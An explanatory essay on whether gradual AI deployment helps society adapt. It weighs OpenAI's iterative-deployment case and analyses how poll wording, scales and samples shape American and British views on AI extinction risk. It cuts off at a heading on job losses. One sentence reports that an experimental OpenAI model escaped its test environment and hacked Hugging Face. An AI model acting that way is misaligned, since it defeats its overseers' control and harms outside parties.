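# Public opinion on advanced AI risk, and whether gradual exposure helps society adapt

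## The claim that gradual exposure helps society adapt

Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, along with today's strongest models as they approach that level. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders think it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Almost everyone else will encounter it as customers, employees, parents or voters, and will have to adjust at whatever speed it arrives.

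Many AI developers think society adapts best to advanced AI when it arrives in small steps. Under a policy usually called iterative deployment, a company releases successively stronger systems to the public so that both the company and society learn from each one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the policy's best-known advocate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy was "quite controversial at the time" but had since become the industry standard.

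### OpenAI's case

The main early source for this claim is OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy each stronger system as it came, because a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It would also let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped to avoid a situation in which humanity had only one attempt, without any chance to practice first.

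Altman had given a looser version of this claim a little earlier, in a January 2023 interview. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he describes ChatGPT as a very weak and imperfect system that would get a little better each year. Schools were already arguing about cheating, and he thought it better to start such arguments early than to surprise everyone with the finished technology. He was somewhat reassured by Covid, when society adapted to massive changes faster than he would have guessed. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back its technology for much longer than people would like.

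Developers also learn from deployment, and OpenAI has always made this part of the argument. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that people misused the company's models in different ways from those it had feared most, which it could not have learned from research alone. This is decent evidence that developers learn from real use, but not that the public does.

This claim rests on a belief that AI progress is continuous. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment, and that it initially held back its 2019 language model GPT-2 for this reason. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this account (Fortune, 2025). The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from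 the current one.

If progress comes in jumps, practice with weak systems prepares people for much less. OpenAI partly conceded this in 2023, when it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably move fast in its final stages. The company therefore expected the fastest change to come at the end, when the systems are strongest and mistakes do the most harm.

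### Two early objections

Altman told OpenAI's 2023 developer conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address the safety challenges of AI. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, the Florida Institute of Technology philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected that the phrase explained almost nothing about how this would work. He argued that releasing a product with known faults repeatedly and gradually does nothing to remove the faults. He imagined a drug company telling people to start taking its drug now, to get a feel for a world in which such drugs are more effective. Drug makers have to test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting before selling them to the public, and he wanted the same burden of proof for AI.

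Mizrahi is right about the slogan, though the 2023 written statement does describe a mechanism, in which people get time and firsthand experience before rules are made. His comparison is also limited, because a trial with a few hundred volunteers can show whether a chatbot worsens depression, but it cannot show how a school system or a labour market reacts once everybody has the chatbot. Measuring that reaction is also a problem for OpenAI's argument. A release to everyone at once leaves no comparison group, so nobody can say afterwards how much of society's adjustment came from the gradual approach.

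The writer Scott Alexander criticized the pace of OpenAI's releases in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to the 2023 statement. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one AI, then wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, with GPT-4 due within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. He granted only that OpenAI was not doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

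His standard is too strict. No society has fully adapted to the car, and waiting for full adaptation would mean never releasing anything. But his distinction between small steps and slow steps is sound. OpenAI mostly promises small steps, while the benefits it lists (understanding, new rules, a changed economy) need slow ones.

Alexander also worried that the releases themselves use up time, because popular products draw in money and speed up research. He pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose forecast for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, though he thought the forecasters had overreacted. He then reconstructed, as charitably as he could, why a careful company might hurry anyway:

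- A company with a lead over less careful rivals can spend that lead only once, and should spend it late, when the systems are dangerous enough for researchers to learn something from them.
- Fast research now uses up the cheap improvements in algorithms early. Later progress then depends on buying enormous computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
- Strong systems that arrive early may cause a frightening but survivable accident years before the truly dangerous systems exist, leaving time for a concerted response.

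He doubted all of it. Leads had not lasted, since competitors had comparable language models within months. The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also depends on companies becoming cautious just when their products become most valuable, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis. The accident argument matters most for public opinion, because it relies on alarm to save the situation.

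### The claim in five premises

Written out in full, the claim that gradual exposure helps society adapt needs each of the following to hold.

1. People meet weaker systems first. This fails if capability jumps, or if a developer keeps several generations of stronger systems to itself and then releases the last of them.
2. They notice and judge the risks. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has to learn something from it about what a far more capable system could do, or hear it from somebody else.
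3. Their concern produces a response. Voters press legislators, customers press companies, and hospitals or schools rewrite their own rules. In OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* the company credits firsthand experience with bringing various stakeholders into the conversation more effectively. A conversation is still some way short of a rule.
4. The response finishes before stronger systems arrive. A law that legislators draft with one generation of models in mind may take effect two generations later.
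5. Lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. A habit of checking a chatbot's facts is useful while its errors are ones a person can spot.

The claim can fail at any of these points, even if the others hold. For example, if legislators act promptly on a well-informed public's worries but stronger systems arrive first, the rules will be designed for earlier, weaker systems.

Some adaptation does not depend on public concern. A bank's fraud team can change its telephone checks before public opinion shifts, and a developer can fix a fault that no user has noticed. So if the public never became concerned, the case for gradual exposure would lose the part that depends on democratic pressure, but it would not fail entirely. OpenAI had that part in mind when it wrote of people collectively figuring out what they want.

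The fifth premise, that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, is the hardest to check in advance, because no one can tell which lessons will carry over until the stronger system exists. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks that admission should change the plan. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of superintelligence killing everyone, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid that, rather than forge ahead and work it out along the way. The disagreement depends on whether people will survive the first serious failure and be able to study it. If they will, developers can learn by deployment, which is how most engineering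 has become safe. Otherwise, experience with weaker systems has to be good enough to get the first dangerous one right.

OpenAI's own doubts centre on the fourth premise, which concerns time. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that society has to contend with each successive level of capability and that this "requires time". He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. In July, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt viscerally, and said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He thought society needed time to become more resilient to the new capabilities.

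NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* presents this as the first time Altman had acknowledged such a need, though OpenAI had written in 2023, in a parenthesis, that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt. The company gave the idea more weight in 2026. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* recounts that by the end of September Altman had also endorsed a call for pacing from Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In 2023 OpenAI had expected gradual release to give society time to adapt, but by late 2026 it was saying that somebody might have to slow the development itself.

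### Three rates that people confuse

That shift is easier to follow after distinguishing three speeds, all of which people describe by saying "AI is moving fast." Capabilities grow inside laboratories at one rate, companies release systems at another, and people start using them at a third.

In one hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes training in January a model that writes referral letters as well as an experienced secretary. The laboratory tests it until June and then puts it on sale. The firm that supplies a family doctor's practice with software needs another year to add the model to its product, and the practice manager waits for advice on patient privacy. Two winters later, half the doctors still dictate their letters, and the laboratory has trained three more models.

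The real history of ChatGPT has the same gaps. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman says that the underlying model had been available to outside developers for about ten months before OpenAI added a chat interface. OpenAI kept urging developers to build something similar, but they didn't quite do it. The capability already existed and had, in a sense, been released, but the public noticed only when the product became easy to use.

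"AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, bases its argument largely on how slowly technologies diffuse. Diffusion is the process by which more people, teams and firms decide to use a technology. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. It compares AI to electricity, which did not produce the expected productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned whole buildings and reorganized work around the new power source.

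User counts therefore overstate how far a society has adapted. Altman told a television audience in December 2025 that the world had adopted no other technology this fast, Fortune (2025) reported. A month earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". By August 2026, according to iProfesional's *El CEO de OpenAI admitió su error*, Altman was admitting that businesses were changing more slowly than he had expected after GPT-4. These statements are compatible because hundreds of millions of people can try a tool within three years while their employers' procedures stay much the same.

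Iterative deployment directly changes only the release rate. In STVP's *Responsible AI deployment* (2024), the transcript of a talk at Stanford, Altman said that as models became more capable, OpenAI would have to deploy "even more iteratively", with smaller updates than the major ones it used to release every couple of years. Smaller updates make each change easier to adapt to, but they don't reduce the total change people have to adapt to in a year.

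Slow diffusion delays many harms, but it also means that few people have experience to learn from, and what they learn may concern systems that the laboratories left behind some time ago. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats the speed of progress in laboratories as not directly relevant, because it holds that risks come mainly from deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against that view, because the model responsible was still in testing. In 2025 OpenAI described two possibilities without choosing between them. AI might spread like earlier technologies, in which case ordinary policy would be enough, or superintelligence might develop and spread too fast for ordinary regulation to have much effect.

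### Terms and survey designs

Whether people notice the risks, and whether that leads anywhere, is partly a matter for surveys, and some everyday words need fixing first.

Concern is a respondent's stated worry about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that she is "very worried" hasn't said how likely she thinks a disaster is. Trust is willingness to rely on a named party or system, so a man may trust a chatbot to check his tax return but not trust its maker to report an accident. Exposure is contact with AI, either direct, such as drafting an essay with a chatbot, or indirect, such as watching a news item about AI. Adaptation means changes in skills, defences, rules or habits that reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability. For example, a family adapts if it agrees on a password after hearing that fraudsters can clone voices, but not if it merely stops finding cloned voices strange.

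Survey designs differ in what they can show about changes in opinion. A repeated cross-section asks a new sample the same question each time, so it can show that the national average has moved but not which people changed their minds. If concern and AI use both rise in such a series, that is weak evidence that the use caused the concern. A panel survey questions the same people again, so it can show individual changes, though the people who drop out may differ from those who stay. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different messages or question wordings, so any difference between the groups' answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from what they read.

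## How question wording changes the answer on extinction risk

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, pollsters asked Americans in three national polls whether AI might end humanity. The headline figures put the share who were worried at 63%, 73% and 33%.

The first was a Politico poll by the London research firm Public First. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported the upper end of its scale, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported the lower end. The next was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last was a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos. The Pulse of NH published ABC's account of it in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

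| Poll | When and who | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
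| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults on an Ipsos panel | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, among other possible consequences | 33% "high risk" |

The figures differ largely because they include different answers. The 63% is the total for Politico's top three answers, including "moderate". The 73% combines Quinnipiac's "very" and "somewhat" concerned, while the 33% includes only people who called the risk high. Without "moderate" and "somewhat", Politico's figure drops to 37% and Quinnipiac's to 38%, so the share of Americans who gave a strong answer is between 33% and 38% in all three polls.

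Such close agreement is partly luck, because the pollsters asked for different judgements. In September the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who accepted that figure could, without changing her belief, tell Public First that the risk was significant, tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, and hesitate in a third interview over whether one chance in ten counts as "high".

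Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. It asks about a threat that systems that do not exist yet "could potentially" pose. It also measures concern, which is ambiguous. When YouGov used a similar question in 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls on AI, pointed out that "concerned" might mean how probable respondents thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. In its own poll that April, Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all.

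Some of the people Quinnipiac counted as concerned were probably thinking of people misusing AI. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS asked about harm, though, which includes far more than extinction.

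ABC's poll asked about extinction alongside more familiar dangers. Of its respondents, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction may seem more remote beside these risks than when a poll asks about it alone.

The choice of cut-off also affects how divided the parties appear. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so the parties appear to agree at that cut-off. Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters rated the risk "moderate" or higher. ABC found that 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats called the risk high.

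All three polls were also taken at an unusual time, when a researcher had just quit Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed that news, The Straits Times reported. Public First was interviewing people within days of the first headlines.

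### Respondents who agree with anything

Many older polls on AI and extinction put a statement to people and asked whether they agreed. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner, and survey researchers call this acquiescence. A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest truly hold the belief. Then:

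observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

If 10% of respondents agree with any statement and half of the rest hold the belief, the poll will show 55%, a small error. If only 5% of the rest hold it, the poll will show 14.5%, almost three times the true figure. The inflation equals *a*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the share who agree with anything and *p* is the share of the rest who hold the belief, so it is largest for beliefs that few people hold.

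Pollsters can measure *a*, the share of people who agree with anything, by giving half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. In the model, agreement with the statement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, and agreement with the opposite is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 + *a*, so *a* is the amount by which the two percentages together exceed 100%. In experiments of this kind with true and false news stories, the estimate was about 5% on a careful online panel and between 12% and 15% on a less careful one.

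In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos asked more than 4,400 adults about AI and humanity's future. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reported that 61% said AI could threaten it and 22% disagreed. The formula gives a corrected share of 59% if 5% of respondents agree with anything, and 54% if 15% do. There would be no majority only if 22% did. A majority therefore remains after a realistic correction, although "could threaten" is a weak claim that a person can accept while thinking the threat very unlikely.

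The formula does not fit the Politico poll, where respondents chose from a range of risk levels. Scales like that have a different weakness, which is that people with no firm view tend to choose an answer near the middle. "Moderate" was the most popular of the three upper answers among both Trump and Harris voters, and the 63% headline figure depends on counting those responses.

### Can 61% and 63% both be right?

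Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo that asked 1,770 adults how likely they thought various statements about AI's future were. Of those polled, 61% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Another question found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

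The first two groups must overlap. Together they come to 124% of the sample, so at least 24% of respondents called both outcomes likely.

This is a contradiction if "likely" means more probable than not, because two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot both have a better than even chance. But "somewhat likely" is loose enough that someone could consistently use it for both a 40% chance that AI levels off below human ability and a 40% chance that it gets out of control.

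The statements are not exact opposites either. A system could conceivably escape human control without being smarter than people overall. The first statement also combines two claims, and nearly everyone would accept the claim that AI will keep improving.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is another possible cause. If it explained all of the overlap, at least 24% of the sample would have to be people who agree with anything. Removing that 24% from the sample cuts the share who said AI was likely to destroy humanity from 53% to 38%. But 24% is far above the rates found in experiments, so acquiescence probably explains only part of the overlap, and loose use of "likely" most of the rest. Either way, the poll shows that 53% of Americans would not call the destruction of humanity unlikely, which is a weaker finding than that 53% expected it.

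### One statement, two levels of agreement

Polls that use the same wording can still get different results. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives signed it. A few days later Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. That summer, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 70% of registered voters agreed with it.

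The gap between 59% and 70% may partly reflect differences between registered voters and all adults, or change over the two months between the polls. The answer options alone could also produce a gap of this size. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% would agree and 12% would take a neutral position. Among the 85% who took a side, 69% agreed. A poll that makes it harder to stay neutral can therefore report 70% agreement without anyone being more convinced.

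Agreement with the statement is also weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly want governments to prioritize the risk, just as they might with a severe pandemic. The summer poll included a question that was even easier to agree with, whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could. Only 62% of voters in the same poll were concerned about AI's growth, so some evidently thought AI could threaten human existence without being concerned about it.

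The age pattern can even reverse from one question to another. In YouGov's poll that spring, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, against 29% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities likewise found in April that younger people were more inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely. Yet in its June poll, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Young people may have had other priorities that they did not want AI to compete with, but the poll cannot show whether that was the reason.

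Campaign groups sometimes add a condition to the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Most people would probably say something similar about aircraft or medicines developed that way. Someone who trusts regulators can give the same answer as someone who expects disaster, so the result can't be read as a forecast without knowing how likely respondents thought it was that safeguards would be missing.

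### Asking for a number

Vague words are less of a problem when respondents give a probability, as Rethink Priorities asked them to do in 2023. The results are too old to describe opinion today, but they still show how much the question's format affects the answers.

In April of that year, Rethink Priorities began by adding a deadline to the question. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% had said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. The two pollsters also used different answer labels, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop from 44% to 22%. The drop from 22% to 9% came within a single poll, so the deadline is the obvious explanation for it.

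A June survey asked people how likely AI was, as a percentage, to cause human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities estimated an average answer of 26%, a median of 15%, and a most common answer of about 1%. A large group gave very low numbers, but a smaller group gave very high ones, which pulled up the average. From the same data, a journalist could report that Americans put the risk of extinction at one in four or that the typical American puts it at one in a hundred.

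The percentages also help show what people mean by "not at all likely". In the earlier survey, an estimated 66% described extinction from AI that way. When people could give a number, only an estimated 13% would answer exactly zero. The longer period accounts for some of that difference, but many people seem to use the phrase for a small chance. If so, interpreting it as a denial overstates how many people have dismissed the risk.

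Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the percentages imply, and that their answers could be very sensitive to how a pollster asks the question. It also suggested asking for the probability of several different threats at once, to show whether a respondent who says 15% for AI says 15% for everything.

### Naming a threat without being prompted

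Every poll so far mentioned AI to the respondent first. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to lead to humanity's extinction in the next 100 years and gave them three blank spaces to fill in. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers then checked them by hand.

An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%, and natural disasters at 10%.

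YouGov asked a similar question in Britain in 2023, but let people pick up to three threats from a list, and 17% chose AI. The list did not raise every figure. Climate change got 38%, less than in Rethink Priorities' open-format survey. Rethink Priorities thought this was partly because nearly all of its own respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share in the open format too, but it was almost half lower than in YouGov's poll.

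Rethink Priorities offered two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible as a cause of extinction once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list makes it seem like an acceptable answer.

In its April 2023 poll of Americans, Rethink Priorities checked whether embarrassment was leading people to understate their worry. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who hide their own view will still be honest about everyone else's. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. The gap might mean some respondents were hiding their worry, but people may also overestimate how alarmed others are.

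The strictest wording allows only one answer. In the same April poll, an estimated 4% of Americans picked AI from a list as the single most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. A campaigner could therefore get a large number by asking whether AI could ever threaten humanity, and a sceptic could get a small one by asking for the single greatest threat. Both results could be accurate, but the sceptic's question measures rank, and people can rank AI low while still thinking it dangerous. The open question better shows what people already have in mind. The British survey predates the warnings of September 2026, and repeating it would show whether those warnings led many people to name AI unprompted.

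### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Respondents also have to decide what "AI" refers to. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a question Ipsos had used. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured as "AI".

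Most respondents had chatbots such as ChatGPT in mind. Other answers included fitness trackers, medical software, virtual assistants and the algorithms behind search engines, and some people imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. They also differed in whose benefits they considered. Only 36% had considered any effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and in this group 31% said the benefits were greater while 39% said they were not. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% said they were not.

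Second Raven went too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. Nobody assigned respondents to think about society or about themselves, so people who already disliked AI may have been more inclined to talk about its social harms. Respondents also explained their answers after giving them, when it is easy to come up with reasons. The interviews do show that a single percentage can combine opinions about a fitness tracker with opinions about the future of work.

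This problem affects extinction questions less, because they usually specify "advanced" or "future" AI and people don't expect everyday products like fitness trackers to cause extinction. But the description of AI can still affect the answer. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a couple of months later and found that 48% did. It was unsure why, but suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile.

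### Who answers the questions

Pollsters recruit online respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, a company selects households at random and invites them, so nearly everyone has a known chance of taking part. Ipsos used such a panel for the ABC poll. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually for small payments. YouGov and Prolific, which Rethink Priorities used, both recruit this way.

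Opt-in samples need heavier statistical correction. For its 2023 polls, Rethink Priorities estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. It then weighted the estimate for each group by that group's share of the population, so that groups overrepresented on Prolific did not count for too much. This corrects only for the characteristics in the model. People who answer surveys for money may still be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, income and party. Rethink Priorities partly tested for this by also weighting its June sample for internet use, which made little if any difference, but no online poll can reach people who are never online.

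Careless respondents can also distort results from opt-in panels, particularly for extreme answers. If a tenth of a sample clicks at random on a question with five options, those clicks add about two percentage points to each option's share. That would nearly triple a true figure of 1% but barely change one of 17%. Random clicking therefore cannot explain away Politico's "almost certain" group.

Neither type of panel removes the effect of wording, and the published margin of error does not include it. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 1.9 percentage points for ABC's 2,545 respondents. (ABC gives 2 points, and 2.8 for questions it put to only half the sample.) Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33% differ by 40 points, which is more than sampling error could plausibly explain.

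### Opinions that people hold weakly

A respondent may also have had no opinion until the pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic argument for this in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a small group held steady views, while the rest changed their answers almost at random. National totals can still look stable because the random changes cancel out.

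Questions about extinction from AI seem likely to draw pseudo-opinions, since few people have had to make a decision based on that risk. Rethink Priorities raised this worry about its own April 2023 poll, saying it wanted its questions to draw out real attitudes "rather than pseudo-opinions". The contradictory answers in the Yahoo poll also suggest that some respondents had no settled view. A panel survey like Converse's would show how many people give the same answer when asked again some months later.

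Even a stable opinion may not matter much to the person who holds it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

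One explanation is that voters don't care, as the headline says. Another is that they tend to list problems they think politicians can do something about soon, such as prices. Some may also have answered "likely" in the loose sense that made the Yahoo results confusing. A person who expected her children to die because of AI would surely rank AI above petrol prices, so it is hard to believe that most of that 27% meant the word literally.

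### What a poll of this kind can establish

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on AI opinion and warns that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. It also notes a lack of good studies that track opinion over time. The polls are still useful, though they are much safer to rely on for some purposes than for others.

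Comparisons within one poll are the safest, because the same people answer in the same format on the same days. The share of ABC's respondents who saw a high risk was 40 points larger for hacking than for extinction, and that difference does not depend on exactly what "high" means, provided people used the word consistently. Asking the same question of new samples over time can also show whether concern is rising, even if the absolute level of concern means little.

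The absolute level is best treated as a range. In four 2026 polls by different organisations, with different wordings and scales, between 27% and 38% of American adults or voters gave a strong answer. Some of them agreed too readily or used "likely" loosely, so the share who firmly expect extinction is probably lower. But the idea is clearly no longer fringe, and when a politician mentions it, a good part of the audience will accept it as a real possibility.

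These poll results partly support the second premise of the claim that gradual exposure helps society adapt, which is that people notice and judge the risks. Millions of Americans recognise the danger when a pollster describes it. The percentages don't show how they came to that view, because someone who has watched an AI agent make a mess of her files can give the same answer as someone who has only seen *The Terminator*.

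## Concern about AI and trust in those who run it, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has put the same question about AI to Americans every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the series up to a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. These are the percentages who felt more concerned than excited:

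| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Every age group rose by a similar amount that year. ChatGPT became famous in the same period and is the obvious explanation, but the surveys used a separate sample each time, so they can't confirm it. The share who felt mainly excited fell from 18% to 9% over the five years.

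The national figure has hardly changed since 2023 because large changes in two age groups offset each other. Concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30, after a small dip in 2024, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Pew's headline is about the younger group, though the fall in the older group is nearly as large.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern clearly kept rising only among the young, even though AI systems improved enormously. This suggests that concern doesn't depend only on what the systems can do. Some of the rise among the young may also have come from new adults who were already worried, rather than from people changing their minds. Americans aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for Pew's adult survey in 2021. The published trend can't show how much of the rise came from this group.

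### Why Gallup's series looks different

Gallup runs a yearly survey with Bentley University that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same three years were 52%, 50% and 52%.

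Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or excited about AI, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good. A woman who finds a chatbot useful at work but dreads what AI will do to her son's career could tell Gallup that AI does equal harm and good, and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited. Gallup's figure might have fallen between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's stayed about the same because people had found uses for the tools without becoming less worried about the future. This is a guess, since neither pollster asked people to explain their answers to both questions.

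In 2026, 52% told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Quinnipiac University Poll offers no such option when it asks about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and it gets higher figures for harm, 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. By late September the figure was little changed, at 53%. The two pollsters ask different questions, but both found that opinion clearly worsened between 2025 and 2026.

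Pew's rise over that year, from 50% to 52%, could be chance. Its 2025 sample had 5,023 people and its 2026 sample 3,488, so for simple random samples the margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.25/5,023 + 0.25/3,488) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

Weighting makes the true margin of error somewhat larger, so Pew's series is consistent with a slight worsening or none. Opinion may also have stopped souring by mid-2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 39% of Americans expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative and 18% expected it to be positive, both unchanged from the spring.

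Pew and Gallup agree most about adults under 30. The share of this group who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew, using a separate sample and different questions, also found a large increase in concern among them, which makes this the best-supported trend in American opinion on AI.

The evidence that young adults now worry more than older people is weaker. In Pew's series, they have caught up with people over 65 but not passed them. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 35% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers. Young adults are, however, more likely to say that AI is bad for society. The Pulse of NH reported that 65% of adults under 30 said so in October's ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

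### Expected job losses

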